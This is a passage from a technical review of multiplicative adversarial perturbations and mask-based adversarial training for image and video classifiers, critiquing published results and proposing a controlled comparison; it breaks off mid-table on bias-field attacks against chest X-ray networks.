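Globerson and Roweis tested their method on 12 pairs of MNIST digits that are fairly hard to tell apart. They compared it with an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), which is the same linear classifier without the adversary. They trained both on 50 complete images of each digit and tested them on 300 images with 0, 25, 50, 75, 100, 125 or 150 pixels deleted. They used another 200 images with the same number of deletions to choose K and C. They repeated the experiment on 20 random samples.

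The error rates appear only as curves, on an axis from about 10% to 40%. As more pixels are deleted, the error of the classifier trained against deletion rises more slowly than that of the SVM. However, the test deletions were random, and the adversary acted only during training. A random deletion usually removes a less important pixel than the adversary would, which explains why the best K was well below the number of pixels deleted. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 deletions, for example, performance improved only up to K = 25.

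*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) follows the same protocol and specifies that the deletions fall on non-zero pixels. This makes the test much harder. Only about 140 of the 784 pixels in an average MNIST digit are not close to black, so deleting 150 non-zero pixels would leave little of the digit. If the deletions fell anywhere in the image, 150 of them would remove only about a fifth of the digit.

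Dekel and Shamir also attacked their trained classifiers with a greedy adversary that deletes the most valuable pixels first. Their training method prepares for worst-case deletion too, but it caps the size of each weight so the classifier has to rely on many pixels. On MNIST, it had a lower error than the SVM under this attack. Training against deletion can therefore make a classifier, at least a linear one, more resistant to worst-case deletion. However, deleting an informative pixel used up more of the adversary's budget, so the budget was not a plain count of pixels.

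Dekel and Shamir constructed a dataset with 20 features and noisy labels, then added two features that were exact copies of the label. Both an SVM and their own method made no errors with one copy deleted. With both deleted, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, while theirs rose to 22%, only slightly above the lowest possible.

### Random deletions and other factors

Training on worst-case deletions does not seem to be the best way to prepare a classifier for random ones. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) trained linear classifiers on all 60,000 MNIST training images to minimise the average loss over random deletions. When half the pixels in the test images were missing, this training cut the error of a classifier with logistic loss (a form of cross-entropy) by 60%. It also beat Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method at every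 level of deletion. They described that method's improvement over an ordinary hinge-loss classifier as "relatively modest".

The comparison changes the loss function as well as the deletions, so it does not isolate the adversary's effect. But *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) reports a similar result. An SVM trained on random deletions was the most robust method tested, especially with more than half the pixels missing. Neither paper tested worst-case deletions. The chapter in *Dataset Shift* warns that the adversary may be too strong, and that K = 0 may be better when the training set is large or the test data are complete.

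The adversary can also scale features instead of deleting them. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues let it multiply up to K features by any factor between a lower and an upper limit. They tested this on spam filtering, where the features are word counts, so scaling can't add a word that is absent from an email. Accuracy was 74.75% with no adversary, 81.73% with deletion and 83.71% with scaling. The best limits for scaling were 0.5 and 8.

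Scaling by a factor of eight makes sense for word counts, which have no upper limit, but it would push most pixels out of range. Teo and colleagues did not try scaling on images. No one attacked the spam filter, either. The test emails were unaltered but came from different inboxes than the training emails, so the filter improved at handling unfamiliar mail.

### Masks for neural networks

In a neural network, the effect of deleting one pixel depends on which others are missing, so sorting no longer finds the worst mask. Yang and Ji's two methods, xAT and xVAT, use gradients to search for it instead. They are named after adversarial training (AT) and virtual adversarial training (VAT), and the x stands for multiplication. VAT looks for the additive perturbation of a given ℓ2 size that most changes the network's output, whether or not that output was right.

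xVAT makes the same comparison for a masked image. If p is the network's output for x and q its output for m · x, the mask should maximise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ),

where k runs over the classes. D is zero when the two outputs agree. If a mask moves the output for two classes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), D is about 0.23. The calculation needs no label, so xVAT can also learn from unlabelled images.

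xAT uses the cross-entropy instead. Yang and Ji's equations compare the masked output with the network's original output in both methods. Taken literally, this would give xAT and xVAT the same worst mask, because the cross-entropy then differs from D only by an amount that does not depend on the mask. Ordinary adversarial training compares the output with the true label, and xAT presumably does too.

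The classifier then minimises the usual loss on clean, labelled images plus the average divergence over all images, which is multiplied by 1 for xVAT and 0.5 for xAT. Unlike in Mądry and colleagues' method, the network still trains on clean images, with a penalty whenever a mask changes its output.

### Why the mask needs a price

Without any limit, the search would tend to produce a mask of all zeros. This would turn every image into the same blank, so the network could not recover its different answers. Training to reduce the divergence would then push the network towards giving every image the same answer.

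Yang and Ji prevent this by rewarding the mask for each factor it does not set to zero. The mask now has to maximise

D + λ‖m‖₀,

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of non-zero factors. Deleting a pixel forfeits λ, so λ acts as a price, much like z in the quadratic program. Suppose λ is 0.01. Deleting a stroke of 40 pixels costs 0.4, which is worthwhile if it raises the divergence by 0.9. Deleting another 200 pixels costs 2, which is too much if it adds only 0.5.

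Yang and Ji argue that the best mask must lie between all zeros and all ones, but whether this is true depends on λ. The value they report, λ = 1, looks far too high for the formula as printed. An unmasked MNIST image would score 784, one point for each pixel. A mask that deletes 100 pixels would score higher only if the divergence exceeded 100, which would require the network to give some class a probability below e⁻¹⁰⁰. The masks in their pictures clearly hide parts of the images, so their code may divide the number of unmasked pixels by the total number of pixels. Anyone who reimplements the method should check this first.

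### Making an on-off mask adjustable

A factor that can only be 0 or 1 cannot change by a small amount, so it has no gradient. Yang and Ji first give each factor a probability of being 1 and maximise the average score over random masks. That average cannot exceed the score of the best mask. But an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks, too many to average over, and drawing a few masks at random still gives factors that jump between 0 and 1.

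The hard concrete relaxation replaces the jump with a slope. The program keeps one adjustable number, log α, for each pixel value. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid[(ln(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β],

m = 1.2s − 0.1, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 2/3. Stretching s slightly beyond that range before clipping means that many factors come out at exactly 0 or exactly 1. For the others, a small change in log α produces a small change in m, which gives the program a gradient. The shares follow from the formula:

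| log α | Factor exactly 0 | In between | Factor exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 2 | 3% | 37% | 60% |

The sum of each factor's probability of being non-zero replaces the count of non-zero factors, and this sum also changes smoothly with log α. Many pixels are therefore dimmed during training rather than removed.

### One mask per image, or a generator

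Yang and Ji tried two ways of choosing log α. The "transductive" version stores a separate log α for every pixel value of every training image, about 154 million of them for CIFAR-10. The "inductive" version trains a very small additional network, the generator, which takes in an image and returns its log α values. The generator can make masks for images it has never seen.

Both versions update the mask parameters to raise the divergence and, in the same step, update the classifier to lower it. This saves time, but unlike with PGD, the classifier changes before the search for a good mask has finished.

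The generator is also limited to a single 3 × 3 filter, so its output at each pixel depends only on that pixel and its eight neighbours. It could learn to hide bright areas or edges, but it cannot identify the strokes that separate an 8 from a 3. Yang and Ji show that its masks start out almost uniform and later cover the salient parts of each image, but on an MNIST digit, any filter that responds to brightness would pick out the strokes.

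The generator may not have moved far from its starting point either. Yang and Ji trained it with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.000001 or 0.000002, and Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. Over the 50,000 updates on MNIST, a weight could move by about 0.1 at most. Even if all nine weights moved that far in the same direction, log α in a white area would change by only 0.45, since white is 0.5 on their centred scale. It would have to change by about 4 for the mask to go from usually keeping a pixel to usually deleting it. Unless the starting filter happened to be good, these masks were probably well short of the worst case.

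In Yang and Ji's variant with doubled masks, a mask value of 1 doubles a pixel's value, and only 0.5 leaves it unchanged. The reward from the ‖m‖₀ term is therefore the same for doubling a pixel as for leaving it alone. They give no separate results for this variant.

### Accuracy and training time

The main comparison is with VAT in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels. CIFAR-10 had 4,000 labelled images and CIFAR-100 had 10,000. The table gives accuracy on clean test images:

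| Dataset | VAT | xVAT, mask per image | xVAT, generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.64% | 98.02% | 97.82% |
| SVHN | 94.23% | 93.99% | 94.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.18% | 85.82% | 86.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.71% | 61.30% | 61.76% |

On CIFAR-10, the generator version makes about a tenth fewer errors than VAT. On MNIST it makes 60% more, even though centring had allowed the masks to change the background. On SVHN the results are nearly equal. Yang and Ji say their methods "match or outperform" the best existing ones, which is fair for the two CIFAR datasets but not for MNIST. On CIFAR-100, an older method that does not use adversarial perturbations reached 61.35%, within half a point of xVAT.

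With labels for every training image, the differences are smaller:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.89% | 93.24% | 73.58% |
| AT (ℓ∞) | 99.21% | 93.90% | 74.04% |
| xAT, generator | 99.18% | 93.70% | 74.62% |
| VAT | 99.36% | 94.19% | 75.02% |
| xVAT, generator | 99.08% | 93.88% | 75.30% |

Every method improves on ordinary training. The multiplicative methods trail their additive counterparts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and lead on CIFAR-100.

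These are averages over five runs, but Yang and Ji do not report how much the runs varied. An accuracy of 75% on 10,000 test images has a sampling uncertainty of about 0.4 points, so xVAT's lead of 0.28 points on CIFAR-100 could easily be chance. Its lead of 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 with few labels is more convincing. However, Yang and Ji took the VAT accuracies from *Virtual Adversarial Training*. They also wrote their own version of VAT, but say only that its accuracies were similar.

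They used that version to compare training times, in seconds per pass through the data:

| Dataset | VAT | xVAT, mask per image | xVAT, generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.31 | 4.54 | 4.33 |
| SVHN | 54.3 | 36.6 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.3 | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.5 | 39.3 | 34.4 |

xVAT with a generator is about a third faster on the three colour datasets and no faster on MNIST. VAT needs an extra trip forwards and backwards through the classifier to find its perturbation, while xVAT needs only the much smaller generator. The MNIST classifier is itself small, so there is probably little time to save. The table does not show how long each method takes to reach a given accuracy.

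### Regularisation or resistance

Yang and Ji conclude that training on masks "can lead more robust DNNs" (deep neural networks). Their experiments do not test this, because they never attacked the trained networks with either masks or additive perturbations. The experiments do show that the penalty acts as regularisation, helping a network do better on new, unaltered images. An ordinary network can be very accurate on clean images and still fail completely under attack, as Eykholt and colleagues' MNIST network did.

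It is also unclear whether the masks need to be adversarial even for regularisation. Yang and Ji did not compare them with random masks that hide the same number of pixels. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, random rectangles lowered the error on CIFAR-10 by up to 0.86 percentage points, while xVAT lowered it by 0.64 when trained with all the labels. The experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that choosing the masks adversarially helped.

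No one seems to have published a replication of xAT or xVAT. Masks are still common in training. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution* (2025) describes ten masking methods, such as hiding random cells of a grid, and lists regularisation and robustness among their shared aims.

### Training on masks to earn a guarantee

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that mask training can bring resistance. They worked with PatchCleanser, a defence against stickers that replace one square patch of an image. PatchCleanser classifies copies of the image with one or two square masks applied. The 36 possible masks are placed so that any patch of the stated size fits under at least one of them.

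If the network classifies a clean image correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks, no such patch can change the defence's answer. The mask that covers the patch gives the right label. Another mask may leave the patch visible and give a wrong label, but adding the covering mask corrects it, and the defence rejects a minority label that a second mask changes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that pass this test, so it is also the accuracy under the worst of the 666 combinations.

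With ordinary training, almost no traffic signs passed. One mask over the centre could hide the digits of a speed limit, and central masks raised the error of a small network to between 50% and 59%. Saxena and colleagues then trained on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. They tested on 2,000 images, with patches covering 2.4% of each:

| Network and training | Clean images, with defence | Certified | Under patches, no defence | Under patches, with defence |
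|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The certified accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.4 points. Training on random masks, without searching for the worst one, was therefore enough to greatly improve accuracy against worst-case masks. It probably helped that the test used the same 36 masks as the training, and that there were only 666 combinations to learn, far fewer than for a mask that can delete any set of pixels.

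The resistance did not carry over reliably to patches. Without PatchCleanser, mask training raised ResNet-50's accuracy under patches by about four points but lowered the small network's by about six. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, so part of these differences may be due to chance. They also did not choose the worst pair of masks for each training image. A program could find that pair exactly because there are only 666 combinations, so this would be a good setting for comparing worst-case masks with random ones.

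## Attacking with small factors, and testing which training resists

Lo and Patel's attack on video classifiers, MultAV (Multiplicative Adversarial Videos), keeps every factor close to 1, so its changes are hard to see, whereas Yang and Ji's masks plainly hide parts of an image. Lo and Patel also used MultAV against adversarially trained classifiers, which makes their experiment the most direct evidence on whether training on additive perturbations protects against multiplicative ones.

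### The step, and when it goes backwards

MultAV works like PGD, except that each step multiplies or divides a pixel value where PGD would add or subtract:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ · α^sign(gᵗ)).

Here α is slightly above 1. The attack multiplies a pixel by α if its gradient is positive, divides it by α if the gradient is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the gradient is zero. The projection Π then brings every pixel back within the ratio bound ρ and the pixel range.

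For the pixels (0, 0.5, 0.8) with g = (2, −0.5, 0.1), α = 1.01 and ρ = 1.04, the first step gives (0, 0.495, 0.808). If the signs stay the same, four steps would multiply or divide the nonzero pixels by 1.0406, which exceeds ρ, so the projection stops them at the bound, (0, 0.481, 0.832). The black pixel stays at 0 even though it has by far the largest gradient. Lo and Patel used five steps with ρ = 1.04, which can reach the bound only if α is at least the fifth root of 1.04, about 1.008.

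The formula uses the sign of g, but the attacker is choosing a factor, and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the factor is x · g, so the exponent should be sign(x · g). On the raw pixel scale this makes no difference, because x is never negative and a black pixel stays at 0 whatever the exponent. On a scale with negative values, the formula's exponent has the wrong sign wherever x is negative. Suppose a normalised value is u = −0.5 and g = 1, so the loss rises as u rises. The published step multiplies by α because g is positive. With α = 1.04, this moves u to −0.52 and lowers the predicted loss by 0.02. Dividing by 1.04 instead moves u to −0.481 and raises the predicted loss by 0.019.

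The earlier three-pixel example shows the effect on a whole image on the centred scale, where u = x − 0.5. Both versions take one step with α = 1.04.

| | Black pixel | Grey pixel | White pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value x | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | |
| Centred value u | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient g | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Factor from sign(g) | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1/1.04 | |
| Predicted change in loss | −0.100 | −0.004 | +0.010 | −0.094 |
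| Factor from sign(u · g) | 1/1.04 | 1/1.04 | 1/1.04 | |
| Predicted change in loss | +0.096 | +0.004 | +0.010 | +0.110 |

The uncorrected step would help the classifier, with a predicted change in the loss of −0.094. In practice the program would probably also clip to the pixel range, which would return the black pixel from a raw value of −0.02 to 0 and make the predicted change +0.006. The error would then be harder to notice, because the attack would just look weak and the classifier would look robust.

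On standardised photographs, roughly half the values are negative, so about half the pixels would move the wrong way. On centred MNIST, most would. To avoid this, a program can either multiply the raw values and normalise afterwards, or use sign(u · g) on any scale. A quick test is to take one tiny step, say with α = 1.001, and check that the loss rises on nearly every image.

Under an ℓ2 limit on the logarithms of the factors, the best step is proportional to x · g, so the sign alone is not enough. A step proportional to g would use too much of the allowed change on dark pixels, even when every input is positive.

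In Lo and Patel's own results, the attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 7.19%, which would be surprising if it had been changing half the pixels in the wrong direction.

### Results on action videos

The network had to name the human action in short video clips from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips covering 101 actions. Under the ℓ∞ version of the MultAV attack, its accuracy was 7.19% after ordinary training, 41.61% after adversarial training on additive perturbations and 47.00% after adversarial training on multiplicative ones.

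Additive training gained 34.4 points over ordinary training, about 86% of the 39.8 points that multiplicative training gained, so most of the protection carried over. Lo and Patel instead stress the remaining gap of 5.4 points and, correctly, present MultAV as a challenge to defences designed for additive attacks.

They also tested a version with an ℓ2 limit and several attacks confined to part of the picture, such as a rectangle, a border around the frame, or scattered single pixels. The advantage of multiplicative over additive training ranged from 0.30 to 15.12 percentage points. On a standard UCF101 test split of about 3,700 clips, the smallest gap is about 11 clips, which could easily be chance, and the largest is about 560, which could not. Additive training seems to protect almost as well as multiplicative training against some of these attacks, but much less well against others.

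The comparison favours multiplicative training in one respect, because the network trained on MultAV faced the kind of attack it was trained on, while the network trained on additive perturbations faced an unfamiliar one. Lo and Patel report no test of the multiplicatively trained networks on additive attacks, so those networks may be more robust in general, or they may have gained resistance to MultAV by losing some resistance to additive perturbations.

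The two budgets, a ratio bound of 1.04 and an ε of 4/255, are also only roughly equal. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a rule for matching such budgets in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-adaptive Attacks*. They attacked networks that remove shadows from photographs, and limited each pixel's change to a share r of its value because noise in a dark shadow is easy to see. They set ε to r times the image's average pixel value, so both budgets allow the same average change.

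By this rule, a ratio bound of 1.04 matches an additive bound of 4/255 on a frame whose average stored value is 100. It matches 4.8/255 on a frame as bright as the average ImageNet photograph, about 120, and 2/255 on a night scene with an average of 50.

The rule equates the largest possible average change, and nothing guarantees that the two attacks then do equal damage. In Wang and colleagues' test they nearly did. They attacked one shadow-removal network with 20 steps of PGD and measured the quality of its output by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a lower value means more damage:

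| Dataset and relative budget r | No attack | Additive attack | Multiplicative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTD, 8/255 | 30.58 | 19.40 | 19.68 |
| ISTD, 16/255 | 30.58 | 16.44 | 16.62 |
| ISTD+, 8/255 | 32.73 | 26.44 | 27.28 |
| ISTD+, 16/255 | 32.73 | 22.74 | 23.65 |

The additive attack did more damage in every row, but always by less than one decibel. The network produced images rather than labels and had ordinary training, so these results are little evidence of which adversarial training works better. But they do suggest that matching the average change is a reasonable starting point.

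Even with an equal average, the limits on individual pixels differ. MultAV can change a nearly white pixel by about ten stored levels, while a network trained with ε = 4/255 has only been trained on changes of up to four. Part of the 5.4-point gap may therefore come from the size of these changes rather than from multiplication. Additive training with ε = 0.04, or about ten levels, would be a good control, because it allows every perturbation within a ratio bound of 1.04. If the gap disappeared, the difference between multiplicative and additive training would not have been the cause.

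A five-step attack is also short. Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps for their CIFAR-10 evaluation, and a longer attack would probably lower both the 41.61% and the 47.00%, perhaps by different amounts.

Finally, these figures are for videos and may not hold for still images. A clip of 16 colour frames at 112 × 112 pixels has about 600,000 values, nearly 200 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the predicted rise in the loss adds up over all of them. A factor of 1.04 may therefore have much less effect on a single small photograph.

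### One matrix for every image

The attacks so far compute new factors for each image. A universal perturbation is the same for every image in a dataset, so the attacker computes it once. Zamichos, Mygdalis and Pitas (2022), in *Properties of Learning Multiplicative Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Data*, write the general case as

x′ = Tx + b,

where T is a matrix and b a list of amounts to add. Earlier universal attacks leave T as the identity matrix and look for a good b. The new method, MUAT (Multiplicative Universal Adversarial Transformation), sets b to zero and looks for a good T.

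There are two versions. The diagonal version is an ordinary multiplicative perturbation, except that each pixel position has the same factor in every image. The full version uses a matrix to make each new pixel value a weighted sum of all the old ones. On MNIST that takes 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, compared with 784 factors for the diagonal version. The full version is not a multiplicative perturbation in the usual sense, because it can copy brightness from one pixel to another.

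Zamichos and colleagues start from the identity matrix and minimise

λ · L(Tx, ŷ) + 1 − s(x, Tx),

where ŷ is a wrong label, L is the loss for that label, and s is a measure of how similar the two images look. A larger λ puts more weight on fooling the classifier and less on keeping the image intact. They compared MUAT with two additive universal attacks. UAP builds its perturbation by accumulating small changes that fool one image after another, and SGD-UAP optimises one over batches of images. They aimed for similar accuracy under all four attacks and then compared the damage to the images. In the table, "error" is the mean squared error, the average squared change per pixel value. STL-10 is a dataset of 96 × 96 colour photographs in ten classes.

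| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 error | STL-10 accuracy | STL-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.73% | 0 | 62.87% | 0 | 77.58% | 0 |
| MUAT, full | 5.91% | 0.0315 | 15.78% | 0.0935 | 19.87% | 0.0383 |
| MUAT, diagonal | 9.12% | 0.0997 | 14.98% | 0.0642 | 21.17% | 0.0244 |
| UAP | 12.5% | 0.1011 | 17.58% | 0.7958 | 21.98% | 0.2208 |
| SGD-UAP | 11.35% | 0.0206 | 14.85% | 1.0340 | 21.8% | 0.2079 |

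On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, both versions of MUAT reach about the same accuracy as the additive attacks with a much smaller error. On MNIST, SGD-UAP has the smallest error, so the general claim that MUAT adds less noise does not hold there by this measure. It does hold by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The full version of MUAT scores 0.83 on MNIST and SGD-UAP scores 0.40. But MUAT optimises similarity directly, which Zamichos and colleagues give as the main reason for its high scores.

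The diagonal version has the smaller error of the two on both sets of photographs, yet on MNIST its error is more than three times that of the full version. Black pixels are a likely reason. A diagonal matrix leaves a value of zero at zero, so on raw MNIST digits it can only alter the strokes, and must alter them a lot. A full matrix can write on the background. For two pixels, the matrix

T = [1, 0.3; 0, 1]

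turns (0, 1) into (0.3, 1), because the first row adds 0.3 of the white pixel to the black one. It still cannot change an image that is black everywhere.

The settings differ too much for a firm conclusion, though. On MNIST, the full version learned from 60,000 images with λ = 0.005 and a learning rate of 0.0001, while the diagonal version learned from 300 images with λ = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1. The tenfold difference in λ could by itself produce a larger error. On the photographs, the diagonal version's λ was only twice as large, and its error was smaller. So λ is not the only factor, but these figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of the black pixels.

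A bigger problem is that Zamichos and colleagues state that their errors are "within the scale of [0, 1]" but report 1.0340 for SGD-UAP on CIFAR-100. If both images lie between 0 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than 1, so the average squared change cannot exceed 1 either. It would reach 1 only if every value changed from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Either the perturbed images were out of range or the program measured the error on a different scale. A different scale would change how to read the whole column. If the program used standardised values with a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is typical for CIFAR-100, each error must be multiplied by 0.26² to give the raw error. The 1.0340 then becomes about 0.07, which is possible. The diagonal version's 0.0642 becomes 0.0043, a typical change of 17 stored levels, compared with 65 levels if 0.0642 is already the raw error.

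The MNIST figures raise the same doubt. Erasing every digit would give a raw error of 0.112, the average squared pixel value. The diagonal version's error of 0.0997 is 89% of that, so on the raw pixel scale the attack would change the images almost as much as blanking them. But the diagonal version scored 0.81 for structural similarity, and nearly blank images would be very unlikely to score that high. If the inputs were standardised instead, the value that multiplication leaves unchanged was dark grey, so the diagonal matrix could change the black background and the explanation based on black pixels would fail.

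Zamichos and colleagues also propose MUAT for protecting privacy, since someone who knows T can invert it and recover the original pictures. Subtracting one original from its perturbed copy reveals an additive universal perturbation. On MNIST, they needed nearly 784 pairs of original and perturbed images to estimate a full T well enough to restore the classifier's accuracy. The diagonal version lacks this advantage, because dividing a perturbed image by its original gives the factor at every pixel that is not zero in the original. A handful of pairs would therefore reveal most of the factors.

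All the networks in these experiments had ordinary training. Whether adversarial training of either form would stop a universal matrix remains untested.

### What recent tests on still images add

Researchers have recently run large tests on still images in which they train models on one attack and test them on others. None of the tests described here includes an attack that multiplies each pixel by its own small factor, but they show how risky it is to guess the missing result from existing ones.

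*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) has a grid of this kind. Part of it, with accuracy in per cent:

| Trained on | Clean images | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Colour attack | Pixel-shifting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.08 | 70.02 | 29.38 | 33.69 | 0.79 |
| ℓ∞ | 85.53 | 59.36 | 50.98 | 56.27 | 6.34 |
| Pixel-shifting | 87.12 | 5.48 | 0.07 | 5.69 | 56.22 |

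The ReColor attack changes the colours of an image consistently, and the StAdv attack moves its pixels slightly. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives good protection against ReColor but very little against StAdv. Training on StAdv gives almost no protection against ℓ∞ perturbations, although the network is more accurate on clean images. Even among additive perturbations, a network trained on ℓ2 perturbations loses far more accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack than a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations loses under an ℓ2 attack.

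Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. Their set of 21 attacks includes three with ℓp budgets and 17 "semantic" ones, such as fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. They took a CIFAR-10 network that already withstood ℓ∞ perturbations, trained it on a single attack for three more passes through the data, and recorded how its accuracy changed under the others. Training on ℓp perturbations improved resistance to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced resistance to ℓp ones. Summed over all pairs of training and test attacks, the changes in accuracy came to a net loss.

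Additive training might help against multiplicative attacks more than multiplicative training helps against additive ones. The analogy with fog and pixel-shifting suggests this, though only loosely, because those changes differ from an additive perturbation much more than a factor of 1.04 does. The arithmetic of the budgets also suggests it, since multiplicative training never exposes a network to changes in black pixels.

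Nan and colleagues tested three attacks that are a little closer to multiplication. One covers a square of the image with a patch, which amounts to multiplying by a mask and then adding the patch where the mask is 0. The other two are blur and distortion. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, a network with standard adversarial training averaged 33.8% accuracy against the three attacks. Purification designed for additive perturbations reached 43.2%, and their own method, which estimates the perturbation as well as the clean image, reached 70.8%. The low accuracy with adversarial training is a reason not to assume that additive training protects against every kind of perturbation, but all three attacks can change a pixel by far more than 4%.

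### A four-way test

The missing experiment is small. It requires training one network against additive adversarial perturbations and another against multiplicative ones, then attacking both networks with each kind. It should also include both attacks on a network with ordinary training, as a baseline.

The same PGD code should produce both kinds of perturbation, to keep everything else equal. This is easy with Beerens and Higham's separate limit for each pixel, which can be set to ε for additive perturbations or r · xᵢ for multiplicative ones. Each step moves a raw pixel value by a quarter of its limit in the direction of sign(gᵢ), then clips the result. If normalisation happens inside the model, the inputs are never negative and the budget needs no conversion.

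Choosing r is harder. The rule that Wang and colleagues used for shadow images matches the largest average change. One could just as well match the largest ℓ2 size, which means dividing ε by the root mean square of the pixel values. The table gives r under both rules, using the averages for each whole dataset.

| Dataset | ε | r with equal average change | r with equal ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
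| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.90 |

The two rules give nearly the same r for CIFAR-10, so it is the better dataset to start with. For MNIST they differ by a factor of about 2.6, because most of the pixels are black and multiplication leaves those unchanged, so the others must change more. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, the first rule gives an r of 2.3, although an r of 1 is already enough to erase the digit. Since no single r is fair for MNIST, a tester would do better to publish two curves, one of accuracy against r and one of accuracy against ε.

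On CIFAR-10, r = 0.066 lets a white pixel change by about 17 stored levels. A third network, adversarially trained with an additive budget of 17/255, would therefore be trained on a range that includes every multiplicative perturbation in the test. This would separate the effect of the perturbation's form from that of its size, as in the control suggested for the video results. The third network would probably be less accurate on clean images, so the results should also include clean accuracy.

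The test attacks should be stronger than the training attacks, with perhaps 50 steps and several random starts. Differences of a point or two in accuracy may be due to chance. At an accuracy near 50%, 10,000 test images leave an uncertainty of about half a point in each figure, and two training runs with different random starting weights can differ by more than that. Five runs of each kind of training would be enough to detect an effect as large as the 5.4 points in the video experiment.

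It is also useful to count the images that a network classifies correctly under both attacks, because this share can be much lower than the average accuracy. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, the ℓ∞-trained network averaged 48.66% accuracy over twelve attacks but classified only 1.31% of images correctly under all twelve.

If each network does best against the kind of attack it was trained on, multiplicative training is a specialised defence, and someone who expects both kinds should train on a mixture. If the additively trained network resists multiplicative attacks as well as the multiplicatively trained one, there is no reason to train on factors, at least on photographs. The case for multiplicative training would be strong only if it also protected against additive attacks. That seems unlikely on MNIST, because training only on clean backgrounds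 doesn't teach a network to ignore smudges on them.

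## Testing against changes of lighting, contrast and gamma

Ordinary changes of lighting multiply pixel values. A surface reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it, so twice the light gives twice the signal, and a point that reflects nothing stays black. Most cameras store something close to a power of the signal L, such as L^(1/2.2), so doubling the light multiplies all stored values by the same factor, about 1.37, except those that reach white.

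The factor can also vary across the image. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), uneven magnetic fields and coil sensitivity can make one side of a brain look darker than the other. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) describes this unevenness, called the bias field, as a smooth multiplicative field that software estimates and removes before analysis.

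Speckle, the grain in radar and ultrasound images, varies much faster. A radar pixel combines echoes from many small scatterers, which reinforce or cancel one another. Muzeau, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging*, use the standard model

I = R · S,

where I is the measured intensity, R the average reflectivity and S a random factor. S has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so about 39% of pixels lose more than half their intensity and only 3% change by less than 4%. Lo and Patel took the idea for their attack from speckle, but their ratio bound of 1.04 is far milder than speckle in an unprocessed radar image.

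### A smooth attack on chest X-rays

Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, turned the bias field into an attack. They multiplied each X-ray by a field B and worked with log B, so that the product became a sum. When they chose log B separately for each pixel, the attack fooled the network, but the field looked like noise, which no X-ray machine would produce. They therefore made log B a polynomial in the pixel's position,

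log B(h, v) = Σ aⱼₖ hʲ vᵏ,

where h and v are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. A polynomial of degree 10 has only a few dozen coefficients a, so neighbouring pixels get nearly the same factor. The attack can also bend the coordinate grid a little, which lets the field adapt to local features. It takes ten sign-based steps to raise the loss, with penalties for large coefficients and for bending the grid.

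The networks had to tell pneumonia from normal lungs, and were 88% to 89% accurate. The additive attacks had an ε of 0.1. The table gives success rates for images that Tian and colleagues computed on ResNet50 and then also tried on two other networks:

| Attack | ResNet50 | MobileNet | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.8% | 0% | 0.18% |
| Repeated FGSM | 100% | 0.36% | 0% |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 100% | 0.36% | 0% |
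| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 100% | 0.36% | 0% |
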